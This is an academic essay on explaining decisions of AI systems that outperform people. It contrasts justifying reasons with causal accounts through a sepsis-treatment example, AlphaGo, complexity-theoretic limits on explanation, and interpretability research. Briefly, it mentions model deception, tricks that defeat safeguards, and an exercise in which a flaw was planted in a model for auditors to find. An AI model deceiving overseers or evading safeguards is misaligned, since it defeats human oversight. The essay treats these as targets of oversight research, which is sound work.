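# Explaining the Decisions of AI That Outperforms People: Justifying Reasons and Causal Accounts

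## What explaining an AI decision means, and what changes when the AI is better than people

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to the people who use the systems, supervise them or are affected by them. Current systems are hard to explain because nobody writes a neural network's rules by hand. Training on large amounts of data adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and nothing shows what each number means. Older programs were easier to explain. MYCIN, a 1970s system for diagnosing bacterial infections of the blood, could list which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis, and doctors could judge those rules because they had come from doctors.

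When a system decides better than any person can, a complete explanation of its decision may be impossible to give or to follow. One response is to ask instead for reasons that show the decision is at least as good as anything people could have found, even if nobody fully understands it.

Suppose a patient in intensive care has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and her blood pressure is falling. The doctor on duty plans to give more intravenous fluid. An AI system with a better record than doctors over many thousands of patients recommends no further fluid and an early start on a vasopressor, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. The doctor has treated hundreds of such patients and thinks the system is wrong. She is the overseer, meaning the person, committee or agency that must accept, reject or correct what an AI system proposes.

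The patient is invented, but systems of this type exist. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied one in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. A neural network converts a patient's record, in four-hour steps, into a position in an abstract space. The program finds the nearest past patients, uses them to estimate the risk of death in hospital under each of twelve combinations of fluid and vasopressor, and recommends the one with the lowest risk.

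### Three questions inside one "why"

When the doctor asks why the system recommended the vasopressor, she may want a causal account, which describes the process inside the system that led to the decision. The steps just listed are a coarse causal account. They leave out how the network comes to place two patients close together, which largely determines the recommendation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to fill such gaps by finding the computations inside a neural network. An easier and more common approach is to score the inputs. Tools like LIME and SHAP estimate how far each item in the record, such as the patient's age or a blood value, pushed the output one way or the other. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares simplified models of this kind to Newtonian physics, which is reliable over a limited range and misleads anyone who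 does not know where the range ends.

Or she may want to know what makes the recommendation right. Suppose the patient's heart pumps weakly, so that more fluid would collect in her lungs and barely raise her blood pressure. That fact favours the vasopressor, even if the system never detected it. It is a justifying reason, a fact that makes a decision correct whether or not it played any part in producing that decision. Philosophers usually call this a "normative reason" and contrast it with a motivating reason, the consideration the decider acted on. If a doctor chooses the vasopressor out of habit, without checking the patient's heart, the weak heart still makes that choice correct.

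AI research often conflates these two questions. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) notes that the field has not agreed on definitions of "explanation" and "justification". The paper treats a normative explanation as a true answer to the question of why something has its normative features, such as being right or permissible. Input scores do not provide such an answer. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) says that the contributions of individual features do not by themselves amount to a legal or ethical justification. A high score for the patient's age indicates that the output depended on age, but not whether it should have.

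Most often, though, the doctor has a rival treatment in mind. She wants to know why the system chose the vasopressor rather than the fluid, and the answer is a contrastive explanation. Drawing on philosophy and the social sciences, Mittelstadt and his co-authors hold that why-questions generally call for answers that are contrastive, selective and worked out in conversation. Naming the alternative shortens the answer, because whatever favours both treatments equally can be left out. Either of the other two questions can also be contrastive. A causal answer might be that the system would have ranked fluid first if the heart scan had been normal. A justifying answer is that fluid would burden the lungs and the vasopressor would not. These answers fit together here, but the patient's ward could have tipped the system's ranking instead, and the weak heart would still be a reason to prefer the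 vasopressor.

### What people want explanations for

Which answer is useful depends on who is asking. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, give the example "Why is that car red?" Possible answers are that it reflects light of roughly 625 to 740 nanometres, that someone painted it red, that red is the owner's favourite colour, or that the dealer had nothing else. Each can be true, but the first suits a physics lesson and the last suits a conversation about why an owner who dislikes red bought the car. Besold and Uckelman count a reason as an explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, lets the hearer act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. Telling a rejected loan applicant that the algorithm returned a "no" fails this test, as does telling a child "Because I said so."

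The purposes of explanation are fairly well understood. Engineers want to find errors. People who work alongside a system want to learn from it and know when to rely on it, and people affected by a decision want to contest it or at least be able to trust it. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* adds that an accurate but opaque system can make final outcomes worse, because the human decision-maker has trouble working with it, and that challenges to decisions are one way a decision process improves over time. *Just AI Governance* would add information about how to get a decision reviewed and which person approved it, which a patient may care about more than the mechanism.

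Some of these purposes need a causal account. An engineer who suspects that the sepsis system reacts to the ward rather than the patient needs to know what it reacted to. How useful an explanation is to her depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it describes what the system really did. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, seem to offer a convenient source of explanations in their chain of thought, the reasoning text they write before an answer. This text reads like a record of motivating reasons, but whether it is faithful has to be tested.

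For other purposes, the mechanism is irrelevant. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, lists four social problems described by the computer scientist Ed Felten. An algorithm may be secret. It may be too complex for a layperson to understand. It may use defensible information and still reach unreasonable or discriminatory results. Finally, people may understand how it works but still want to know how its decisions fit with a legal or moral code. More detail about the computation would not resolve this last problem, because the people who raise it want justifying reasons.

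### When the system is the stronger party

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, next to one of Lee's. Professionals conventionally held that such a move in that position gave away too much territory, and some commentators at first thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. AlphaGo won that game and the match, 4–1, and professionals later admired the move for the influence it gave towards the centre.

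AlphaGo's developers could look inside the program and report that its network, trained in part on records of human games, put the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in ten thousand. This was part of a causal account, but it did not show that the move was good. AlphaGo's victory shows that it was the better player over the game, but does not prove that move 37 was the best available. A panel of professionals with a veto over AlphaGo's moves might well have rejected it.

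People ordinarily check someone's work by doing it again, which works as long as the checker is at least as good as the worker. When an AI system is better than the checker and their answers differ, the checker is more likely to be the one who is wrong. Philosophers call the system's advantage epistemic authority. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports one theory, on which someone has epistemic authority on an issue if a rational person would judge them able to reach a more accurate conclusion than that person could reach alone. Patients routinely credit doctors with this authority, and the doctor in the sepsis case has to credit a machine with it in her own speciality.

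A disagreement between an expert and an AI also means something different when the AI is more accurate. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each choose between two treatments, one of them correct. The doctor chooses correctly 70 percent of the time and the system 90 percent, and their errors are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. Only the system is right in 0.9 × 0.3, or 27 percent, of all cases, and only the doctor is right in 0.7 × 0.1, or 7 percent. The system is therefore right in 27 of every 34 disagreements, about 79 percent. If the two accuracies were swapped, it would be right in about 21 percent. Disagreement with an expert was a useful warning that the system might be wrong when the system was less accurate, but when the system is more accurate, disagreement usually means the expert has missed something.

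When the doctor and the system disagree, the system is usually right, but the doctor is right about one time in five, and the percentages can't be used to tell which cases those are. According to the reliability view, she should follow the system anyway, because a good enough track record justifies relying on it without any explanation. Doing better than always following the system requires information about the individual case.

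How often overseers are in this position depends on the field. Mathematicians can write machine-checked proofs in a formal language, which lets a program verify every step without a person redoing the work. No program can certify a medical treatment plan step by step in this way.

In diagnosis, AI has scored well above physicians on test cases. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, in which several AI "doctors" propose, test and dispute a diagnosis, found the expected answer in 83 percent of complex cases and 80 percent of a separate set from emergency departments, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The complex set consisted of 304 particularly hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians with textbooks and internet search reached 36 percent on the complex cases and 47 percent on the emergency cases, according to Park's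 *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor") (2026). However, those physicians were internists and general practitioners, and in a hospital such patients would go to specialists. The evaluation was a simulation and did not establish outcomes for patients.

Treatment is harder to score because a plan has to fit the patient's preferences and the health system's means, and sometimes the right decision is to wait and watch, as *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* points out. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) had physicians grade initial treatment plans for about 150 synthetic primary-care patients on a scale from 0 to 100. Plans from eight doctors averaged 61.2, compared with 83.7 for Doctorina, a commercial medical system, and 86.6 for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's general-purpose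 model. The reviewers rated 26.3 percent of the doctors' plans poor or very poor, against 5.3 percent of Claude's. Most of the researchers work for the company behind Doctorina, which matters less for Claude's result because Claude is a competitor's model, but the treatment comparison was exploratory and the cases were synthetic.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), however, found that in a working clinic, primary-care doctors' plans scored better on practicality and cost than those of AMIE, a conversational medical AI. The doctors had more context, including the transcript of AMIE's interview with the patient. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) also reported that doctors were better at weighing treatment options. A system that prescribes better than specialists in every respect is therefore still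 an idealisation, though no longer a remote one.

An AI can be better than doctors on average without being better for every kind of patient. On the records of 6,928 patients not used in training, the recommendations of the sepsis system that Sivaraman and his co-authors studied had a significantly higher estimated value than the treatments doctors had actually given. Among patients for whom the viable treatments varied widely, the doctors' treatments had a slightly higher estimated value, though the difference was not statistically significant. The system's performance relative to doctors was significantly worse for these patients than for all others. So the 90 percent in the calculation above is an average over different kinds of cases, and the figure may be lowest in those where a doctor most wants advice.

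The same researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians a set of complex cases. Always following the system's single recommendation would have produced an optimal treatment choice 31.8 percent of the time. Physicians who saw the recommendation and decided for themselves chose an optimal treatment 56.3 percent of the time. They were still skilled enough to correct poor advice, often by choosing a neighbouring combination of fluid and vasopressor. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1 percent of the time, but the difference from the advised group was not statistically significant.

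A person who consults an AI that outperforms them does not automatically perform as well as the AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 percent for those with access to a language model and 74 percent for those without it. The model on its own scored 16 points above the group without it. Access to the model gained the doctors almost nothing, possibly because they could not tell when to defer to it. The gain was much larger in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), where nine primary-care physicians went from 50.5 to 70.0 percent adherence to guidelines after reviewing AI recommendations. One of them rightly refused advice to start a thyroid hormone before a confirmatory test. Without the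 AI, the physicians had fallen short mostly by omitting things, such as a test or safety check, and a doctor can recognise an omission as soon as someone points it out, even if she would not have thought of it herself.

### The argument for a different aim

That gap between finding a good answer and recognising one makes it attractive to change the goal of explanation. The argument for doing so has five premises.

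1. For AI systems that decide better than people, a complete causal account that people can follow is usually unavailable.
2. What the overseer has to decide is whether to accept the system's choice over the available alternatives.
3. Reasons can settle that question without full understanding.
4. Overseers can tell sound reasons from merely persuasive ones.
5. Justifying reasons suffice, even when they are not what moved the system.

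Explanations should therefore aim to meet the comparative standard, which requires showing that the system's choice is at least as good as every alternative people could have proposed.

The premise about causal accounts is only that people cannot usually have one that is both complete and intelligible. It allows for coarse descriptions, like the one of the sepsis system, and for a complete printout of every multiplication in the network, which exists in principle but nobody could follow.

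The doctor at the bedside, as overseer, has one patient and a few options for the next hour. She does not have to certify a theory of sepsis or a piece of software, so her question is already contrastive, asking why she should choose one treatment rather than another. If the patient's weak heart rules out more fluid, that can settle the choice between fluid and a vasopressor, even though she could never reconstruct why the system ranked all twelve combinations as it did. Zerilli defends a related view in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, that an explanation in the everyday vocabulary of beliefs and aims will often be enough to assess whether an automated decision is justified. Officials also explain their own high-stakes decisions in this vocabulary.

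The fourth premise is about the people who hear the reasons. A language model can write a fluent case for almost any treatment. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), which warns about institutions delegating judgment to systems whose reasoning they cannot fully examine, calls for "something better than persuasion". The premise is that overseers can get this. If the premise holds, the doctor's acceptance of the point about the weak heart depends on whether it is true and relevant, and she would not have accepted an equally fluent argument for the wrong drug.

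The fifth and last premise is that learning about the vasopressor is enough to accept or reject the choice. The closest rival view accepts the earlier premises but still requires the reasons to be faithful, because an overseer who hears a good argument for the vasopressor learns about the vasopressor but not about the system. A defender of the reliability view, by contrast, thinks reasons are unnecessary once the system has a good record.

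In the sepsis case, an explanation that met the comparative standard would show that starting the vasopressor is at least as good as giving more fluid, waiting another hour, or any other plan the doctor or her colleagues might have proposed. It would not need to rule out a better treatment that no one has thought of, or show how the network reached its answer.

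## Why a complete causal account may be out of reach

The argument's first premise is that when a system decides better than people do, they usually cannot have a causal account of its decisions that is both complete and intelligible. Several authors have tried to show that such an account is impossible, first with informal arguments and more recently with theorems. The theorems rule out less than the papers' titles suggest, and most of the support for the premise comes from experience with real networks.

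### Too much to report, too little room

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, claims that certain decisions made by advanced AI have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He also claims that no human could completely understand a completely accurate explanation of certain decisions, even if the system supplied one.

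Yampolskiy gives the example of a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. Listing all hundred facts and the network's weights would be accurate but useless to the applicant. Naming only the two most important facts would be readable, but the other 98 also contributed, and a decision based on those two alone could have been different.

A counting argument is meant to show that this holds in general. There are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits but only 1,023 shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can shorten every ten-digit string without giving two of them the same abbreviation. The same is true at any length. If a long string encodes a decision along with the data and model behind it, some decisions cannot be shortened without losing information. A system could confine itself to decisions with short explanations, but Yampolskiy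 objects that it would then sometimes miss the best one.

The counting argument proves that incompressible strings exist, but not that any actual system's decisions are among them. Most long strings are incompressible because they are random noise, but a network that has learned something useful is not random noise. Yampolskiy also treats an omission as an inaccuracy, but a statement can leave out nearly everything the network computed and still be exactly true. For example, the bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her if her income had been $3,000 higher and everything else unchanged.

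The claim about comprehension is more speculative. Yampolskiy compares a superintelligent system talking to adults with adults talking to small children, and predicts that people will be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ scales are designed to compare people with one another, so they probably can't measure how difficult an explanation is. Yampolskiy also takes an ideal explanation to be a proof that the decision is correct, which is a justifying reason. For example, a chess program could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves.

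Sarkar (2022) argues in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that explanations have to compress models more and more as the models grow. Researchers found early on that too much information overwhelms people and undermines an explanation, and later studies in several settings supported this. An explanation can therefore contain only a limited amount of information, however large the model is. For instance, a text of 1,000 characters holds at most 7,000 bits at seven bits per character. A network with one billion parameters of 16 bits each holds 16 billion bits, over two million times as much, and for seven billion parameters the ratio is 16 million. Pictures can convey more than text for the same effort, but the ratio still rises with the size of the model.

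These ratios exaggerate how much the reader loses, because much of what an explanation drops may not matter. Sarkar himself notes that physicists model many aspects of fluid flow with equations that ignore the particles in the fluid. People also explain themselves well enough without knowing anything about their neurons. A boy who says he ate his brother's dessert "because he stole a sausage from me first" has told his mother what she wanted to know. The number of parameters may also be a poor measure of complexity. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network is likely to contain a much smaller one that could have matched its performance if trained alone.

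A complete account of a decision would also have to explain how the training data produced the network's weights. Sarkar estimates that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to get through the training text of GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

### An inequality between performance and explanation

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) states the conflict between size and readability as a theorem that relies on two standard measures.

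The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. The shortest program that prints a record of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the record itself. The conditional complexity C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that prints the answer y when given the question x.

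Perplexity measures how badly a system predicts the right output. If the system gives the right output a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8 and the log perplexity, in base 2, is 3 bits. A system certain of the right output has a log perplexity of zero.

Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program, the interpreter, can use it to compute the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. They do not try to define what makes an explanation understandable. They assume only that an understandable explanation has to be short, so that proving there is no short one is enough. For an explanation of ℓ bits, they prove that

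log perplexity + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on the system, the question or the answer. The inequality also holds on average over all the questions and right answers in the environment where the system works. It follows that four things cannot occur together: an environment whose right answers are complex, good performance, short explanations and complete faithfulness.

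The proof reconstructs the right answer from the explanation. Someone who has the question and a completely faithful explanation can compute the probability the system assigns to each possible output. They can then give more probable outputs shorter code words, so that an output with probability 1/8 needs about three bits. The explanation followed by the code word for the right answer is therefore a program that prints that answer, given the question. Its length cannot be less than C(y | x), which is by definition the length of the shortest such program. The logarithmic term covers the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends and the code word begins.

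Suppose a doctor asks a language model for a written treatment plan, and the shortest program for printing the right plan, given the patient's record, is 3,000 bits long. The model's log perplexity is 1,000 bits, which is reasonable for a page of text because many other wordings would have been just as good. Ignoring the constant, the explanation and the logarithmic term must make up the remaining 2,000 bits. The logarithmic term is about 22 bits, so the explanation needs at least 1,978 bits, or about 280 characters. If a better model reduced the log perplexity to 500 bits, the minimum would rise to about 350 characters. Better performance therefore requires a longer explanation, but in this example the minimum is still only about sixty words.

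### How much the inequality rules out

The inequality applies to one question at a time, and the minimum length it sets for an explanation is never much longer than the answer. A program can always print an answer by quoting it in full, so C(y | x) exceeds the length of the answer by at most a constant. Approving or refusing a loan takes one bit, choosing among the sepsis system's twelve combinations takes 3.6 bits, and choosing a point on an empty Go board takes 8.5. For decisions like these, the minimum explanation length is negligible.

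The minimum may be low even for a long answer, because Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length but not its running time. A short program could find the best move in Go by trying every possible continuation, although it would not finish in the lifetime of the universe, so the best move has very low complexity given the position. A proof also has low complexity given the statement to be proved, because a short program can search through all possible proofs in order of length. The inequality therefore sets only a low minimum in games and mathematics, where AI can far outperform people. Suzuki and Wang list the neglect of running time as one limitation of their work.

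Answers require a long explanation when they contain information that the system predicts well but that no short program could generate, such as a memorised table of drug doses. Variety in the right answers is not enough to require one. Suzuki and Wang point out that if they replaced complexity with entropy, the usual measure of unpredictability, the inequality would no longer constrain the length of the explanation.

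A short explanation may also be possible because of the constant c. In the proof, c includes the length of the interpreter, so a longer interpreter lowers the minimum length of the explanation. A program that could turn an explanation in English into exact probabilities would have to encode English and a good deal of medicine, and might be billions of bits long. For an answer of ordinary length, the inequality would then set no minimum. People can be brief for the same reason when they explain themselves to colleagues who already know the subject.

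The theorem is a greater obstacle to an account of everything that happens inside the network. Suzuki and Wang note that it still applies if the system's internal values are counted as part of its output. A network with 32 layers of 4,096 values each, at 16 bits per value, produces about two million bits for every word it reads, or two billion for a thousand-word patient record. We don't know how far a program could compress those values, but an account that had to reproduce all of them could easily be too long to read. This supports the first premise in its most literal sense, but only for a kind of account that hardly anyone wants.

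An explanation of the system's whole behaviour must be at least about as long as the explanation for any single question, so the inequality covers it too, but it does not add up the lengths for different questions. The obvious complete explanation is the list of the network's weights. Suzuki and Wang calculate that this list would be 56 billion bits long for a small network of seven billion weights, stored in eight bits each. They estimate that a person reading day and night would get through about four billion bits a year, so reading the list would take 14 years. The proven minimum may be only a page. The theorem does not exclude a faithful explanation of intermediate length, such as 200 pages, which a regulator's staff could read in a week.

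Suzuki and Wang show that a system can do well in a complex environment and still be much simpler to describe than the environment. They start with a simple set of probabilities for the possible outputs and move a tiny amount of probability from one output to another that is extremely complex. An exact description of the environment now has to identify the complex output, so it must be very long. A system that ignores the change has a short description and still performs almost perfectly.

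Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that it is a hypothesis that the environments in which people use AI are complex in the required sense. Nobody can compute this complexity for a real environment. Their evidence is that computers could not generate text well until very large models arrived, which suggests that no short program can. They conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations will never be completely faithful. That is a reasonable precaution, but their theorem places no limit on explanations that fall slightly short of complete faithfulness, such as one that gives every probability to within one percentage point.

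### Simpler explanations are wrong somewhere

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity to prove a limit on explanations of whole systems. Rao defines an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the system. If the explanation's shortest program is shorter than the system's by more than a fixed constant, the explanation must give a different output from the system on at least one input. Otherwise the two would be the same function, and the explanation's program would also compute the system, contradicting the assumption that the system's shortest program is longer.

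This result is secure because it is almost true by definition. For the same reason, it doesn't show how often an explanation goes wrong, which might be for one patient in ten million. The relevant comparison is between the explanation and the shortest program that does the same thing as the network, not the network's full list of weights. For a billion-weight network that had learned to add numbers without error, that program would be a line of code.

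Rao also calculates how large an explanation would be as a table. For a system whose output changes gradually with its inputs, one can divide each input into ranges and record one output for every combination. With ten ranges per input, three inputs need 1,000 entries and twenty inputs need 10²⁰. If the cases that occur in practice vary in only a few independent ways, the table's size depends on the number of those ways instead of the number of inputs. These sizes are sufficient, but many systems need far fewer entries, and a system that always recommends the same drug needs only one.

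Rao derives a trilemma for regulators from the complexity results. Regulators cannot combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations. They can restrict the systems, tolerate some error, or stop requiring that people be able to follow the explanations. The proof measures error by the worst case, so one badly explained input outweighs any number of well explained ones. This measure suits an agency that must rule out even a single catastrophic exception, but it is too strict for a doctor, who would be satisfied with an explanation that failed for one patient in ten million.

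All three options also depend on the assumption that explaining a system means imitating it. The fact that a patient's heart pumps weakly is a reason to choose the vasopressor, even though it does not imitate the sepsis system. Rao's theorem therefore does not apply to explanations that consist of justifying reasons.

### One decision or one property

An overseer rarely needs to know everything a system would do. Rao proves that an explanation covering only a set of similar cases can always be at least as accurate as an equally complex explanation of the whole system. Rao also proposes that regulators state, for each purpose, which inputs an explanation must cover and how much error they will tolerate. The doctor could ask for an account that holds for patients with low blood pressure and weak hearts.

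A complete causal account can be too long to read even when it covers only a single patient. In an ordinary network, nearly every weight helps produce every output, so a network with seven billion weights performs about seven billion multiplications for each word it writes. A person who checked one multiplication per second would need more than 200 years to check those for a single word.

A contrastive question can be far easier to answer. Suppose the doctor suspects that the system recommended the vasopressor over more fluid because of the patient's ward, not the patient's condition. An engineer can change the ward in the record, leave everything else as it is and run the system again. If the system now recommends more fluid, the ward made the difference for this patient, and if it still recommends the vasopressor, the ward did not. Either result is a true causal answer that fits in one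 sentence and can be found without understanding the network's internals.

Other questions concern a property of the system, such as whether it ever recommends a drug to which the patient is allergic. The answer is one word, so no theorem about the length of explanations rules out giving it. But the answer is hard to establish, because it depends on every patient the system might be used for. Engineers can test many records and still miss one that the system gets wrong. A partial causal account might help if it showed which part of the network handles allergies and what could switch that part off.

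### The case for looking inside

The best-known argument for pursuing causal accounts is in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Amodei argues that many risks of AI arise because people don't know how the models work. Without looking inside a model, engineers struggle to set bounds on its possible errors, find every trick that defeats its safeguards, or detect deception, which is discussed in a later section. Scientists also lose out when a model correctly predicts a protein's structure but gives them no biological insight.

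Amodei's optimism is based on a series of discoveries. Researchers first found single neurons in image models that responded to recognisable things, such as cars or wheels. Most neurons in language models, however, responded to many unrelated words and concepts, because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons. Sparse autoencoders can separate this mixture into "features", combinations of neurons that each correspond to one concept. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. When its researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature influenced what it wrote.

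Researchers have since traced how features act on one another. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a feature for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". This is a causal account that anyone can follow. In a separate exercise, one team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and several other teams searched for it. More than one found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

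These accounts cover very little of any model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be about three percent. When the essay appeared, researchers had traced only a few circuits, by hand, of the millions Amodei expected to exist. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Amodei bet that within five to ten years it would work like an MRI scan for even very advanced AI, but thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts are right, people would have to oversee such AI for some years without such a tool.

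An MRI scan lets a doctor find a tumour without explaining everything the body does, and Amodei wants something similar for AI. No theorem about complete faithfulness rules that out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) express a more ambitious hope in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms a network learns when it generalises, meaning that it does well on cases it has not seen. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this principle holds.

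Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set a stricter standard than predicting outputs. They consider an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match what the network computes at each layer. For example, one program might add two numbers digit by digit while another looks up the result in an enormous table. A description of the first would predict the second's outputs perfectly, but it would not describe how the second works. An explanation that is faithful in this sense comes much closer to a causal account than one that only predicts outputs.

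The reason for optimism is that a network can generalise only by exploiting regularities in its training data, and these regularities also make compression possible. Networks trained on randomised data can memorise it but never learn to generalise. This is a good reply to Yampolskiy's counting argument, which depends on strings without regularities, but it doesn't show that people could understand the compressed account. An algorithm could be a thousand times shorter than the hundreds of billions of words in GPT-3's training text and still be far too long to read. Compression alone doesn't produce understanding either, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge, since a zip file is no easier to understand than the original. A network may also rely on concepts that people lack and would first have to be taught, which a later section discusses.

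Ayonrinde and Jaburi list further limits that would remain even if the conjecture were true. The quality of an explanation depends on its user's purpose and the precision that purpose requires, so no single explanation of a network is the right one. Mechanistic interpretability explains a model, but people mostly deal with systems in which a model uses tools, runs many times or works with other models. An account of one model may reveal little about such a system, just as a study of a single trader may not explain a market. Low-level findings may also fail to add up to a higher-level explanation.

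Current research practice is not encouraging. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. In a small check, the model's answers agreed with the researchers' own 88 percent of the time. Of the 617 papers, 77 percent proposed a new method and more than half claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11 percent each formally defined what an explanation should achieve or included a study with users.

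The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About three quarters had found them at least moderately helpful, often for understanding data or finding errors. Yet 44 percent did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and nearly a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. People who like these methods may have been more willing to respond, so the results could be too favorable. Moshkovitz and her co-authors conclude that explanations rarely influence real work, and that researchers still do not fundamentally understand why AI models produce their outputs.

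The first premise is therefore true of large networks today because of the limits of current research, but nobody has shown that it must remain true. When a short causal answer is available, like the one about the ward, an overseer can still use it.

### Explanations that nobody has to read

The premise would also matter much less if a complete account could be useful even when no one could understand it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a US nonprofit research group, is working towards explanations of neural networks that an algorithm could use even if no person ever read them. The algorithm would estimate things that testing cannot establish, such as how often a network will do something catastrophic. If the true rate is one in a billion runs, a million test runs will almost certainly not include a single case.

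A strict proof about a large network is usually impractical, so ARC works on what it calls heuristic arguments. In these, researchers assume that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection, and then revise the estimate. Number theorists reason this way about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If the two members of a pair were unrelated, about one number in 191 would begin a twin pair. But if the first is odd, so is the second, which raises the estimate to one in 95. Allowing for divisibility by three lowers it to one in 127, and doing the same for every other prime brings it to about one in 145. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but the estimate agrees closely with actual counts.

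For a neural network, the explanation would list the connections among its internal values that affect the estimate. It could have billions of entries, because only a computer would have to process them. As of early 2026, ARC's published work dealt with small networks and networks with random weights, which differ greatly from the models people use.

If the method worked at full scale, it would be more useful to a hospital deciding whether to install the sepsis system than to the doctor on duty. The hospital needs to know how often the system would recommend something disastrous, whereas the doctor has to decide about one patient.

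## Reasons that justify a decision and causes that produced it

A doctor may be able to learn what makes the sepsis system's recommendation right even if she cannot have a complete causal account of it. The argument's fifth premise is that knowing what makes the recommendation right is enough for her to accept or reject it. Whether the premise holds depends on how much the reasons for a decision can differ from its causes, and on what an overseer misses if she hears only the reasons.

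### How reasons and causes come apart

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) defines justifying reasons as all the facts that objectively favour or disfavour an action, so these reasons can conflict. For example, a patient's weak heart may be a reason to give her a vasopressor, while poor circulation in her fingers, which the drug could worsen, is a reason not to. The reasons on both sides together make the decision right or wrong.

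The person acting on a motivating reason only has to believe that it favours the action, so the reason need not be true. Baum and colleagues give the example of someone who eats spinach because they mistakenly believe it is a good source of iron. The choice is still right, since vegetables are healthy anyway.

A true belief can also be a poor reason. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes a man who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the transfusion service will test it. His belief about the test is true and explains why he donates. But he knows that his own doctor could test him without putting anyone else at risk, so the justifying reasons are against donating. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) gives an example of the reverse, in which a chess player chooses a move because it makes the board look balanced,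 and it happens to be the best move available. The move is right, but the player's reason for choosing it gives no grounds for trusting their next one.

Decisions also have causes that are nobody's reasons, such as a doctor's tiredness. Whether a neural network has motivating reasons is disputed. Baum and colleagues apply the term loosely to any information that plays a certain role in determining the output, without implying that the system is aware of it. The causes of a network's output routinely differ from the reasons that would justify it, because networks often rely on proxies, which are inputs that correlate with what matters but do not matter in themselves.

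### A second model that argues the case

Some philosophers have proposed a design, Justifiable AI, that uses the separation between reasons and causes. A black-box model makes a recommendation. A second model, trained on the relevant subject and on moral philosophy, writes an argument that the recommendation is correct. The argument does not reconstruct how the first model reached its answer. A person then reads the argument and decides.

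A decision is correct here if it meets the standards appropriate to its setting. For stacking containers in a port, the standards might be weight and schedule. A medical treatment should suit the patient's interests and priorities, and the evidence should support the outcome the doctor expects. The patient mainly needs to see how the treatment fits her priorities, while the doctor also needs to understand the evidence.

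The proponents' main example is Dave, who has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, but nausea and mouth ulcers would spoil his enjoyment of food. He comes from a culture built around shared meals and would see little point in living without them. His doctor, Susan, favours chemotherapy, but an AI system recommends palliative care. The system based its recommendation partly on Dave's ethnicity, which correlates with features that do matter, such as his preferences. If Susan and Dave learned only that, they might reject the advice as prejudice and choose the worse treatment. If they were instead given an argument about how the treatment would affect Dave's enjoyment of food, Susan would see what she had overlooked.

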